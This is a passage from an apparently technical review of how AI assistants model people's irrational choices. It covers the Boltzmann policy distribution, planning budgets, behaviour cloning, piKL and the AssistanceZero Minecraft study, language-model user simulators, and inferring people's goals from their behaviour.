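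In this model, the person draws a new budget at every step. Once the budget probabilities are fixed, the formula gives a single policy, so past actions no longer affect the forecast, just as in Boltzmann rationality. The model can still predict consistent mistakes, because the budget determines which situations are too hard for the person. A chess player who looks two moves ahead will miss deeper traps, including in positions she has never played. The BPD could usually predict such a mistake only after the player had already made it.

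The results with real people are more modest than this suggests:

| Task | Budget model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated maze agents | 44% | 20% (Boltzmann rationality) |
| Identifying a colour from a person's description | 84.0% | 83.9% (Boltzmann rationality) |
| Next move in human chess games | 44.17% | 43.77% (same search with a different fitted parameter) |

The figures are the shares of correct predictions. The large gain was in predicting agents that Jacob and colleagues had simulated with the budget model itself. For the colour task, the table shows the results when they grouped players by skill. When they grouped games by difficulty instead, the budget model scored 82.7%, slightly below Boltzmann rationality at 83.5%. In chess, plain imitation learning reached 42.06% and a search with one budget for everyone reached 43.64%, so fitting the budget to players of different strengths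 added only half a percentage point.

The inferred budgets followed a sensible pattern. They were larger for stronger chess players, when players faced stronger opponents, and in games with more time per move. Jacob said in MIT News' *To build a better AI helper, start by modeling the irrational behavior* that an assistant could use such a model to step in before a mistake or to adapt to a person's weaknesses. The experiments did not test either use.

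A newer model lets planning depth change from moment to moment. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, train several policies on one shared reward, which they infer from recorded play. Each policy counts rewards over a different number of steps and estimates the rest. A further network then decides how much weight each policy gets in a given state. Kim and colleagues fitted the model to 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway, and tested it on episodes they had held out:

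| Model | Pedestrians, accuracy | Pedestrians, cross-entropy | Drivers, accuracy | Drivers, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 15.67 | 62.9% | 4.42 |
| One fixed depth | 61.0% | 2.11 | 65.4% | 2.68 |
| Mixture of depths, fixed within an episode | 61.7% | 1.66 | 67.5% | 1.74 |
| Mixture of depths, varying with the state | 64.7% | 1.58 | 71.8% | 1.51 |
| Simple rule based on time to collision | 48.5% | 1.17 | 79.4% | 0.67 |
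| Behaviour cloning | 68.9% | 0.95 | 79.4% | 0.62 |

Limiting foresight clearly helped the reward-based model, and letting the limit vary with the state helped further. But for pedestrians, even the best version had a cross-entropy barely better than the 1.61 of a random guess among five actions. It usually ranked the right action first, but was badly overconfident when it was wrong. Behaviour cloning predicted better in both tasks. All the learned models needed human recordings.

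It is also uncertain whether the inferred depth measures foresight. More anxious pedestrians showed less variation in depth (p = 0.033), but the link was no longer significant after Kim and colleagues controlled for participants' scores (p = 0.108). On the highway, their measure of how depth changes near another car did not reproduce well across training runs.

People may also err because they fail to notice something. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) infer from a person's actions which objects they tend to overlook. They tested the method in real driving scenes, but with artificial drivers.

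### Short-sightedness and attitudes to risk

Many biases that psychologists have described can be written as small changes to value iteration. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) lists several, each with one free parameter. A short-sighted person has a discount factor γ that is too low, or counts rewards only a few steps ahead. An optimist multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(ω × the outcome's value), where ω sets the degree of optimism, and rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1.

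The commuter in the earlier example chooses between a 20-minute walk and a bus that is equally likely to take 10 or 40 minutes. With ω = 0.05 per minute, he believes the chance of a fast bus is 82% and expects the trip to take about 15 minutes. He will therefore keep choosing the bus, although it is slower on average.

Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks*, use short-sightedness to decide how to help people who give up on something worthwhile, such as exercises for an injured shoulder. Their model is a chain of states that lead to recovery. It has 11 parameters, including the discount factor, the unpleasantness of each session, the value of recovery and the chance of making progress. If every session brings certain progress, the value of continuing with m sessions to go is

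γᵐ × (value of recovery) − (1 − γᵐ)/(1 − γ) × (cost of a session).

Suppose recovery is worth 10, each session is worth −1 and quitting is worth 0. With γ = 0.9, a patient who is five sessions from recovery values continuing at 1.8, so she carries on. With γ = 0.5, the value is −1.6, so she quits. But the same short-sighted patient would continue if she had only two sessions left. If the sessions were half as unpleasant, she would continue with three left, but not with five.

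The right help therefore depends on the cause and on the timing. Nofshin and colleagues compare two very short-sighted patients, both with γ = 0.1. If the exercises are very unpleasant, the best assistant waits until the last step before recovery and then encourages the patient to think about the future. If the exercises are only slightly unpleasant, the best assistant starts at once by making them easier. The BPD could learn that both patients skip their exercises, but it would give no reason to treat them differently. Nofshin and colleagues tested their assistant only with simulated people, some of whom made decisions in more complicated ways than the assistant assumed.

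Some evidence from real people suggests that short-sighted planning can be improved. In *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids* (2022), AI-generated instructions raised a measure of far-sightedness from 35.1% to 63.8% in a road-trip planning task and from 50.8% to 83.3% in a mortgage task. People also performed better in both tasks. The study compared people with and without the instructions, so it doesn't show how much an assistant would gain by working out each person's planning horizon.

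The clearest test of a causal model with live partners concerns risk. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, use cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics. It replaces each reward R with a perceived value, which is Rᵃ for a gain and −λ(−R)ᵇ for a loss. It also replaces probabilities with perceived ones. For a gain with probability p, the perceived probability is

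w(p) = pᶜ / (pᶜ + (1 − p)ᶜ)^(1/c),

and losses have the same formula with a separate exponent. The person then chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using these perceived values. Including the rationality coefficient, there are six free parameters.

Suppose someone can have $100 for certain or an 80% chance of $130. The gamble is worth $104 on average, so Boltzmann rationality predicts that people will choose it at least half the time. With a = 0.88 and c = 0.61, the perceived value of the certain $100 is 57.5. The perceived probability of winning the gamble is only 0.61, so the gamble's perceived value is 44. The model therefore predicts that most people will take the $100.

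Kwon and colleagues asked 30 people to imagine driving towards a yellow light. If they ran a red light, they would get a $500 ticket, but if they stopped, they would return a rental car late and pay a different fine. Most people preferred to stop even when accelerating was the better choice because the light had only a 5% chance of turning red. The risk-aware model predicted their choices better than the noisily rational one. In a second study, people stacked cups alongside a robot arm that had to keep out of their way. They finished more efficiently with a robot that expected them to avoid risk, and preferred working with it.

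So a correct explanation can improve cooperation with real people, though the BPD has not yet been tested this way. But Kwon and colleagues compared their model with noisy rationality, which can never make a worse option more likely than a better one. The BPD can do this once it has been updated on a few of the person's choices of the worse option. In a short encounter with a stranger, such as at a traffic light, an observer has no time to learn the person's bias, so a model that already includes a common bias has an advantage.

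### Advice that people may ignore

Knowing the best action is not enough to give good advice. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) shows this with a user who first chooses between left and right. Left ends the task with a reward of 0.5. Right leads to a second choice, where right earns 1 and left loses 1. On her own, the user goes left. If she reached the second choice, she would pick at random.

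The best policy is to go right twice, so a naive assistant suggests that. Let p be the probability that she accepts any one suggestion. With probability 1 − p she ignores the first and earns 0.5. With probability p she goes right, and then expects to earn p, because she follows the second suggestion with probability p and otherwise picks at random, which earns 0 on average. Her expected reward is therefore

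(1 − p)/2 + p².

This is below 0.5 whenever p is between 0 and 0.5. At p = 0.25 it is 0.44, so the advice leaves her worse off than no help. An assistant that accounted for this would tell her to go left.

Dieckow and Murena's assistant starts with no data about the user. It has a prior over how likely she is to accept suggestions and over her *fallback policy*, meaning what she does when she ignores them. After each action it updates both with Bayes' rule, using the likelihood

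P(action) = p × (1 if the action was the suggested one, otherwise 0) + (1 − p) × P(action under the fallback policy).

If the user does what the assistant suggested, she may have accepted the advice or may have already intended to do it, and the formula allows for both. To choose its next suggestion, the assistant samples several possible users from its current beliefs, works out the best advice for each, and draws a suggestion from the average of the resulting policies.

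The experiments tested the assistant in a small grid world with only simulated users, who were attracted to some landmarks and avoided others. When users accepted advice at most 30% of the time, the assistant did much better than one that always suggested the task's best action, and about as well as one that knew the user exactly. The most harmful error was greatly overestimating how often the user accepts advice. When users became less willing to accept with each suggestion, the assistant saved its suggestions for the states where they mattered most.

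This model explains only part of the user's behaviour. It separates advice from the user's own habits, but in general the habits must still be modelled separately. The BPD could do this as a prior over fallback policies, though Dieckow and Murena do not try it.

Other simulations support allowing for people's errors when advising them. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022), an assistant that inferred the user's biases did better than one that ignored them. But an assistant can sometimes help people without explaining their errors. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues had 1,600 people play a wildfire-fighting game. An AI removed some of the actions at each step, and people chose from the rest. This improved their decisions, but the method works only where an assistant has the authority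 to take options away.

### If the explanation is wrong

The main argument for the BPD is that a wrong explanation can be worse than none. Suppose the woman with the post has always known that the corridor is open, and takes the long way because she likes the view. Someone shows her the corridor, and she still takes the long way. The BPD gave that choice a probability of 0.93, for a cross-entropy of 0.07. The false-belief model gave it 0.12, for a cross-entropy of 2.1. If she had been mistaken and now used the corridor, the cross-entropy would be 2.7 for the BPD and 0.13 for the false-belief model.

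The BPD would recover from its mistake after a few walks through the corridor, as it did with the commuter who discovered the quicker route. The false-belief model cannot recover, because its only explanation for detours no longer applies, so it will keep assigning each detour a probability of 0.12.

Her earlier behaviour would not have revealed the cause. The BPD gives the first four detours a joint probability of 0.11, and the false-belief model gives them 0.10, so an observer who starts with equal confidence in both models will still have almost equal confidence in them after four detours. Once someone has shown her the corridor, the observer will predict a fifth detour with a probability of 0.54. After seeing her next walk, the observer will be about 90% confident in one model or the other. Combining the models this way would protect against a wrong explanation while keeping most of the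 benefit of a right one.

A wrong model of human error can badly distort inferences about people's goals. Chan and colleagues found that treating a biased person as merely noisy could give worse conclusions about the person's goal than ignoring the behaviour. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies robots that are wrong about which options a person could have chosen, an error close to the corridor case. At worst, the robot infers the opposite of what the person wants.

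However, the explanation can help without being exact. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, a model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed random noise. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that a very small error in the model of a person can cause a large error in the inferred goal, but in its experiments the inferences improved steadily as the models became more accurate. Neither result is direct evidence for the BPD, which makes weaker assumptions than a named bias but still assumes that habits that greatly reduce reward are rare.

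None of these studies compares a causal model with the BPD on the same people. Kim and colleagues cite the BPD but do not use it as a baseline, and Laidlaw and Dragan do not test any model that names a cause of errors. The Overcooked recordings would allow a comparison between the BPD and, for instance, a model that assumes a limited planning budget. The budget model should predict better the first time a player faces a difficult situation, and the BPD should match or overtake it when the player returns to the same situation later in the game.

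## When is it better to collect some human data?

Three years after introducing the BPD, Laidlaw and Dragan returned to the problem with six co-authors and recorded some people. In *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), they trained an AI to help a person build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft. Only the person sees the blueprint of the house. Each player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. Counting every position and type of block, there are over 20,000 possible actions, though usually only a small share are valid. A correct placement or removal earns a point, and an incorrect one loses a point.

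They needed a model of the person to train the assistant, and they compared eight. Two used only the reward. One of these was trained by PPO with a bonus for randomness, which approximates Boltzmann rationality. The other used AlphaZero, which combines self-play with tree search. Three more were behaviour clones, trained on 18 recorded games by five people. The first clone learned from the nine games in which the person built alone, the second from the nine in which an experienced player helped, and the third from all 18. The last three models used *piKL*, which adds tree search to each clone.

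| Model | Cross-entropy, person alone | Cross-entropy, person with assistant | House built after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 100% | 100% |
| Clone (all 18 games) | 1.89 | 1.99 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL (all 18 games) | 1.98 | 2.20 | 75% | 91% |
| People | – | – | 80% | 95% |

A cross-entropy of 1.89 means that the clone typically assigned a probability of about 15% to the action the person took. The PPO model typically assigned it a probability of about one in 200,000. This is worse than spreading probability evenly over 20,000 actions, which would give a cross-entropy of 9.9.

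Both reward-based models had the correct goal, so a wrong goal can't explain their scores. A more likely reason is that the goal doesn't specify the order of work. A house of 100 blocks can be built in an enormous number of orders that earn nearly the same reward, and a model that settles on one of them will predict most people poorly. The reward-based models also built much faster than people. After three minutes, the PPO model had built 79% of the house and people had built 25%.

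The amount of data mattered more than whether it matched the test conditions. When predicting people playing with an assistant, the clone scored 2.15 after training on solo games, 2.06 after training on assisted games, and 1.99 after training on both. But five people is a very small sample, and if the same five played both the training and test games, the scores are weak evidence of how well the clone would predict a stranger.

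### A clone with a memory

The clones used a recurrent network, so their predictions could depend on what the person had done earlier. When Laidlaw and colleagues removed this memory, the best clone's cross-entropy rose from 1.89 to 2.13. They point out that a recurrent clone can implicitly represent a mixture of policies, such as those of skilled and unskilled builders, and infer which one applies from the person's actions. This is similar to how the BPD makes predictions, except that the clone learns to do it from human data.

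Some of the benefit may come from knowing the person's last action, which the clones also received as an input, rather than from recognising individuals. Anyone who has just stepped left will probably step left again, and removing this input while keeping the memory raised the cross-entropy to 2.40.

The paper cites the BPD but does not include it among the eight models. Testing it there would require changing α. If 100 actions were valid and α were 0.2, observing an action once would raise its predicted probability only to 1.2 / 21, or 0.06, compared with 0.55 in Overcooked. The modelled people would then hardly have habits.

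### Good predictions can still mean slow building

The clone predicted single actions better than any other model, yet after ten minutes it had built about half as much as people had. Suppose a builder has to cross ten squares, and a clone steps forward with probability 0.7 and back with probability 0.3. Its cross-entropy on a person who walks straight across is 0.36, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. But the clone itself needs 25 steps on average to cross, instead of ten.

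Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a related cause, *compounding errors*. As *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) explains, a clone learns from situations that people reached. A small mistake can put it in a situation that no one recorded, where it is more likely to make another.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the simplest version of the mathematics. If a clone has probability ε of an error at each of H steps, its first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t − 1). If it never recovers, it loses that step and all the remaining ones, H − t + 1 in total. The expected loss is then about εH²/2 when errors are rare. With ε = 0.001, the clone loses an average of 4.9 steps out of 100 and 18.8 out of 200, so doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the loss. A clone that recovered immediately would lose only 0.1 steps out of 100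 and 0.2 out of 200.

This is close to a worst case, whereas in Minecraft a misplaced block can be removed. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) also proves that a clone trained by minimising cross-entropy can avoid this dependence on the length of the task. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the distance between the clone's whole episodes and the expert's has an upper bound that shrinks as more episodes are recorded. However, the clone's network must be able to represent the expert's policy, and the bound is weak with many candidate policies and only 18 episodes.

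The standard remedy, *DAgger*, lets the clone act, asks the expert for the right action in the situations the clone reached, and retrains the clone on the answers. To model ordinary people this way, researchers would have to ask them what they *would* have done, mistakes included, in situations they did not get into themselves. This would also take more of the participants' time.

Cross-entropy alone therefore can't show whether a clone will make a realistic training partner. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends also running the policy through whole tasks. The Minecraft results support this, since the clone without memory predicted people less well than the clone with memory but built just as fast (43% after ten minutes, against 41%).

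More data does not necessarily solve the problem. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu et al., 2021) discusses the Maia chess programs, clones that each learned from roughly ten million games by players of similar strength. The clone of the strongest group played clearly worse than the people it imitated, except in very fast games. The clones of the weakest players seemed to play better than those players when the clones mostly chose their most likely moves. The proposed explanation is that different players make different mistakes, which average out.

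### How piKL works

Jacob, Wu and colleagues introduced piKL to make clones stronger without making them less human. It starts with an ordinary clone, which gives each action a probability τ(a | s). Before each decision, a tree search simulates many possible continuations. At every situation in the tree, it tries the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c × τ(a | s) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

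Q is the average return the search has found after that action, N(s, a) is the number of times it has tried the action, N(s) is its total number of tries in that situation, and c is a constant. Early on, the second term gives more weight to actions that people often take. As the search tries an action more often, that term shrinks, so the search mostly picks actions that led to good results. The final probability of each action is its share of the tries.

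A formula from Bakhtin and colleagues makes the effect easier to see. Their version of piKL, for the board game Diplomacy, chooses the policy π that maximises

(average return under π) − λ × D(π ‖ τ),

where D is the KL divergence and λ sets how strongly the policy stays near the clone. For a single decision, the solution is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ).

This is the Boltzmann formula with the clone's probabilities as starting weights and 1/λ as β. The tree search approximately penalises the divergence in the other direction, so its formula is slightly different, but the effect is similar. If a clone places the next block with probability 0.3 and wanders off with probability 0.7, and placing the block is worth one point more, then the probability of placing it rises to 0.54 with λ = 1 but only to 0.32 with λ = 10.

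In chess, search improved the clones' accuracy on players of the strength they had learned from. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 54.3% for the strongest group and from 51.1% to 51.3% for the weakest. In Go, accuracy on professional games rose from 57.8% to 58.5%. Jacob, Wu and colleagues think search helps more with strong players because those players plan more deeply. At some settings, the clone with search also beat the plain clone in over 90% of games.

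In Minecraft, search made the clone much faster but its predictions slightly worse. The constant c controlled this trade-off:

| c | Cross-entropy, person alone | House built after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.28 | 82% |
| 30 | 1.98 | 75% |
| 50 | 1.91 | 65% |

Laidlaw and colleagues chose 30 partly because the resulting model built about as fast as people did, so the close match in speed is not independent evidence for piKL. The search also assumed that the other player would do nothing, which may be why piKL fell further behind the clone when the person had an assistant. A search can't try every action, so some actions got a probability of zero, and the cross-entropy is infinite if a person takes one of them. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore replaced the search's output with an approximation of what an unlimited search would give.

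If someone has a bad habit, piKL can undo what the clone has learned about it. Suppose a clone with a memory has observed the commuter and gives the slow route A a probability of 0.90. If the five lost minutes are worth 2 after division by λ, piKL lowers this to 0.55. It applies the same correction every morning, however many times he takes A. The BPD counts the lost reward only once, in its prior over policies, so his behaviour can outweigh it. piKL is therefore better suited to people who play better than their clones than to people who repeat a mistake.

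A smaller λ in piKL gives stronger play that is less like the recordings, so *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) varies λ to model Hanabi players of different strengths. It then trains an AI partner as a best response to these modelled players, while keeping the partner close to human conventions.

### The assistant and its live test

In Minecraft, the assistant also has to work out what the person is building. Laidlaw and colleagues found that PPO learned almost nothing useful, probably because it had to learn both to guess the house and to act on that guess from the same noisy reward. *AssistanceZero* separates these two tasks. One network predicts the house and the person's next action from everything that has happened so far, and a tree search uses these predictions to plan.

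They trained one assistant with each of the eight human models, then paired each assistant with the other models. Assistants trained with piKL models generally did best, and those trained with the two reward-based models did worst. They kept the assistant trained with the piKL model based on all 18 games. When it played with that model in new houses, it built 26% of the house and reduced the simulated person's placements and removals from 245 to 179.

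Sixteen participants then built the same house several times: alone, with the AssistanceZero assistant, with a human expert, and with an assistant trained by imitation. The imitation assistant was first trained to predict 10,000 games generated by the clone, without seeing the blueprints, and then trained on recordings of the human helper. Participants rated its helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for the AssistanceZero assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer placements and removals with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone (p < 0.05).

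Eighteen recorded games were enough to train an assistant that was useful to new people. No one has shown that an assistant trained with the BPD is useful to real people. But the live study compared ways of training an assistant, and no two of its assistants differed only in their human model. The evidence that piKL was the best human model to train with comes from tests with simulated partners.

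### Copying more than one kind of behaviour

A plain clone can blur different people together, and a recurrent network is only one way to keep them apart. Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes (2026), in *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides*, add a latent code m, which they compare to the silent speech with which people guide themselves:

P(a | s) = ∫ P(a | s, m) P(m | s) dm

Their method, MIMIC, first gives short clips of eight recorded episodes to a language model that can process images. The model writes a phrase describing what is distinctive about each, and another network turns these phrases into numbers, which serve as the first codes. MIMIC then trains one network to choose actions given the situation and the code, and another to produce a suitable code from the last few moments of play. A designer can also start the agent with a written description of the behaviour they want.

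The BPD's z stays the same for a whole episode, while MIMIC renews its code at regular intervals. Renewing the code suits people who change their approach halfway through a task, but a habit may be lost if it doesn't show in the last few moments before a renewal.

In a task where a robot has to align a box, MIMIC succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 66% for plain cloning. A version tuned for variety succeeded 72% of the time and behaved in clearly more varied ways than the plain clone. Even a random code did better than plain cloning in this task, so the language may account for only part of the gain. With human proxies in Overcooked, MIMIC raised the score from 115.8 to 151.8 in Cramped Room and from 215.8 to 227.6 in Asymmetric Advantages. However, none of the partners were live people, and higher scores do not show that an agent plays more like a person.

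### Language models as stand-ins for people

Language models have already learned from a vast amount of human writing, so they might serve as models of people without any new human data. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest prompting one to play the user when training a chat assistant. Most of the evidence on using language models this way comes from conversations.

A model trained to be a good assistant tends to imitate customers poorly. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play customers in the same 165 airline and shopping tasks. On an index of similarity to people, the best model scored 76.0, while groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Simulated customers were too polite, gave too much information at once and complained too little. As a result, the AI agent serving them succeeded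 in up to 77.8% of tasks, compared with 63.6% with real people. A more detailed prompt based on these findings lowered one simulator's index from 70.9 to 64.6.

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found a similar difference in decision tasks, where the models were consistent and rational but did not decide as people do. A language model used to predict people would therefore have the same weakness as a reward-based model that leaves out human errors.

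Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, blame the training that turns a language model into an assistant. Before that training, they argue, a model is a mixture over speakers:

P(reply | conversation) = ∫ P(reply | speaker, conversation) P(speaker | conversation) d(speaker)

This has the same form as the BPD's forecast, with speakers in place of policies and human writing in place of the return. A short sample of one person's dialogue narrows the range of speakers. Assistant training works against this because it aims for a single, consistent voice. In five collections of conversations, models without assistant training predicted what people wrote more accurately than assistant models did, although their replies sometimes went off topic. Kang, Wright and colleagues therefore had such a model write several replies and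 an assistant model pick one, which gave the best results overall.

Training on real users helps too. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, started from a corpus of about 200,000 conversations and trained a small model to imitate the users, then rewarded it for conveying the task and for fooling a discriminator. Like the BPD's discriminator, theirs had to keep learning during training. When it was fixed, the model learned to fool it within 75 steps just by writing longer messages in fewer turns. The finished simulator passed a lenient test of naturalness, which required fooling only one of three detectors, in 71.8% of conversations, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5.6-Sol, a much larger assistant model. It both passed this test and carried out its task properly in only 46.2% of cases, but that was still well above the 14.1% for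 the best earlier simulator.

*TRACER* (2026) found a similar result with human judges, who saw pairs of dialogues, one with a real user and one with a simulated user. The judges identified the real user in over 98% of pairs when the simulator was a general language model, but in only 49.5%, no better than chance, when it was a small model trained to simulate users.

A simulator can sound like a person without making that person's mistakes. The behavioural part of Zhou and colleagues' index compares averages over all users, so a simulator could do well on it while treating everyone as the average customer. Kang, Wright and colleagues' approach is closer to the BPD's purpose because it adapts to one speaker. They measured how well it predicts what people write, but did not test whether it learns an error that someone keeps repeating.

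### Cost, goals and new settings

Collecting no data is hard to justify where people are easy to recruit. Eighteen games were enough to lower the cross-entropy in Minecraft from 6.85 to 1.89. Collecting none makes more sense where people are scarce or their mistakes are dangerous. A small sample is also likely to miss unusual habits. If one person in 50 has a certain habit, there is a 90% chance that none of five recorded people will have it, and a 36% chance that none of 50 will. The BPD can still allow for such a habit if it reduces reward only slightly.

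A reward-based model needs a known goal that narrows down what people will do. Soup has to be made in roughly one order, so the reward in Overcooked rules out most of what a cook could do. A blueprint rules out much less of what a builder could do, and a customer's goal of changing a flight hardly determines how politely he asks. In those cases, even a few recordings of people add information that the reward lacks.

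When the rules or the layout change, the reward-based approach has the advantage because it needs no new recordings. If only the goal changes, a clone may still work. For example, the Minecraft clones received the blueprint as an input and could work on houses that were not in their training data. piKL falls between the reward-based approach and a clone, since its search uses the current rules but its clone may be out of date.

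It should also be possible to give the BPD some human data, by replacing its even-handed base distribution with one centred on a clone. Leaving the reward aside, the forecast for an action that the person has taken n times out of N would then be

(n + Cτ(a | s)) / (N + C),

where C is the total concentration, which is 1.2 for six actions at α = 0.2. If the clone gives an action a probability of 0.02, the first forecast is 0.02 instead of 0.17, and after one observation it rises to 0.47. The recordings would supply what most people do, and the observer could still learn quickly that this person does something else.

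## What if the person's goal is unknown?

Suppose the commuter has taken route A four mornings in a row, but the observer does not know whether he wants the quickest way to work. He may be repeating a mistake, or he may like route A. The forecast is nearly the same in both cases. With α = 0.2 and k = 2, the BPD's probability that he takes A again on the fifth morning is 0.93 if he would be better off on B, and 0.97 if he would be better off on A. The difference matters much more to an assistant, because telling him about route B helps only if he is making a mistake.

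*Reward inference*, or inverse reinforcement learning, means working out people's goals from their behaviour. Laidlaw and Dragan expect the BPD to improve it. They argue that if Boltzmann rationality can't explain what people do when the goal is known, it can't recover the right goal from their behaviour either, so a model that predicts people better should also infer goals better. They leave the idea to future work.

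### Behaviour fits too many goals

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

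"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that any reward function is compatible with any policy, because the person's planner, which turns a reward function into a policy, could ignore the reward and always produce the observed policy. More observation doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows the policy perfectly. Whatever an assistant does, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

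Scientists usually deal with too many explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and find that this preference picks out absurd explanations. For a man who always takes route A, three of them are:

- He wants nothing, and takes A regardless of the rewards.
- He gets a reward for doing exactly what he does, and always takes the most rewarding action.
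- He gets a penalty for doing exactly what he does, and always takes the worst action.

Each of these programs contains a description of his policy and a few extra lines. No explanation can be much shorter, because running the planner on the reward has to reproduce the policy. A sensible account of a person is probably longer, since it has to include facts about their biases that the policy alone does not determine. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay. A full account would have to specify why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They argue informally that a sensible account is longer, and state this as a conjecture.

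A more worrying case comes from reversing the signs of both the goal and the person's skill at pursuing it. A man who wants to get to work quickly and is good at it behaves exactly like a man who wants to get there slowly and is hopeless at it. The two explanations are about equally complex, so we can't rule out the wrong one by choosing the simpler.

People nevertheless judge one another's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational, which they could not have learned from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*. The BPD is one way of writing such assumptions down. In their notation, the missing quantity is

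P(policy | reward) = Σ P(policy | reward, planner) × P(planner),

where the sum runs over all planners. The BPD supplies the left-hand side directly, by assuming that people seldom have habits that lose them a lot of reward. This makes the man who is hopeless at being slow extremely unlikely if β is large enough.

The Boltzmann policy distribution does not rule out the possibility that a person is rewarded for doing exactly what he does, which would make his behaviour optimal. An observer also has to limit the possible goals in advance, for example to a few places the person might be going or a few features of a road he might like.

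### The two routes again

With a short list of goals, the observer can apply Bayes' rule to them:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal)

Under the BPD, the last factor is the product of the successive forecasts made for that goal. If the commuter prefers B, the product of the earlier forecasts for four mornings on A is 0.20 × 0.71 × 0.85 × 0.91, or about 0.11. If he prefers A by the same amount, exp(−kp) becomes exp(−k(1 − p)) in the density, and the product is 0.67. The four mornings on A are therefore about six times as likely if he prefers A as if he prefers B.

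Under Boltzmann rationality with a weight of 2 per choice, he is e² times as likely to choose A on a given morning if he prefers A than if he prefers B. Starting from even odds, four mornings on A bring the odds that he prefers A to e⁸, or about 2,981 to 1. The table gives the odds for "he prefers A" over "he prefers B", also starting from even odds. Like the earlier figures for the two routes, these are calculated from the formulas rather than measured in an experiment.

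| Model | After one A | After four | Limit after many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality, weight 2 per choice | 7.4 | 2,981 | None |
| BPD, α = 0.2, k = 2 | 3.9 | 6.1 | 7.4 |
| BPD, α = 0.2, k = 10 | 44 | 2,850 | 22,026 |

If a man prefers B but takes A every morning, Boltzmann rationality treats each choice as a separate mistake, while the BPD can explain them all by a single bad habit. After many mornings, the only policy left is to take A every day. Its weight is 1 if he prefers A and exp(−k) if he prefers B, so the odds that he prefers A can never exceed eᵏ, however long the observer watches.

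Suppose the observer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that he prefers A. After four mornings, Boltzmann rationality raises this to 99.7%, while the BPD with k = 2 raises it to 40% and could never raise it above 45%. The BPD's result seems about right, since his behaviour has two good explanations.

With k = 10, the value for a five-morning horizon, the BPD also reaches 99.7%. With the discount factor used in Overcooked, k would be 200, and the odds after four mornings would be more than 900 million to 1 in favour of "he prefers A". An inverted BPD can therefore be far more overconfident than the model it is meant to improve on. Laidlaw and Dragan chose β to suit their simulated cooks, and that does not guarantee sensible odds on people's goals.

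Under the BPD, choices in several places give more evidence about a person's goal than repeated choices in one place. Suppose the commuter passes four junctions, each with a slower, prettier road, and takes the pretty road once at each. If k is 2 at every junction, the odds that he likes pretty roads are about 240 to 1, compared with 6 to 1 after four mornings on the same road. The odds are higher because one preference explains all four choices, whereas four separate bad habits would be a coincidence. But a single false belief could also explain them, such as the belief that yellow signs mean a closed road. The BPD, as defined, treats errors at unconnected junctions as independent, so an observer using it would mistake that belief for a preference.

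Nobody seems to have published a test of reward inference with the BPD. Lerner planned a test of goal inference but did not run it, and it would have included only his own model and Boltzmann rationality. A test in Overcooked would need a BPD for every candidate goal. Training each one separately would take at least 50 million timesteps, so training one network that receives the goal as an input would probably be better.

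### Learning the biases from data

An alternative is to learn from examples how people turn goals into actions. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this with simulated people in random 14 × 14 grid worlds, where seven squares had rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, took long detours to avoid them, or were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. The tests included each type with and without random noise.

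To avoid the impossibility result, Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This assumption alone does not rule out the sign-reversed explanation, so they added one of two others. In one version, the observer knows the person's goal in some tasks. In the other, the observer knows none of the goals but assumes the person is close to optimal.

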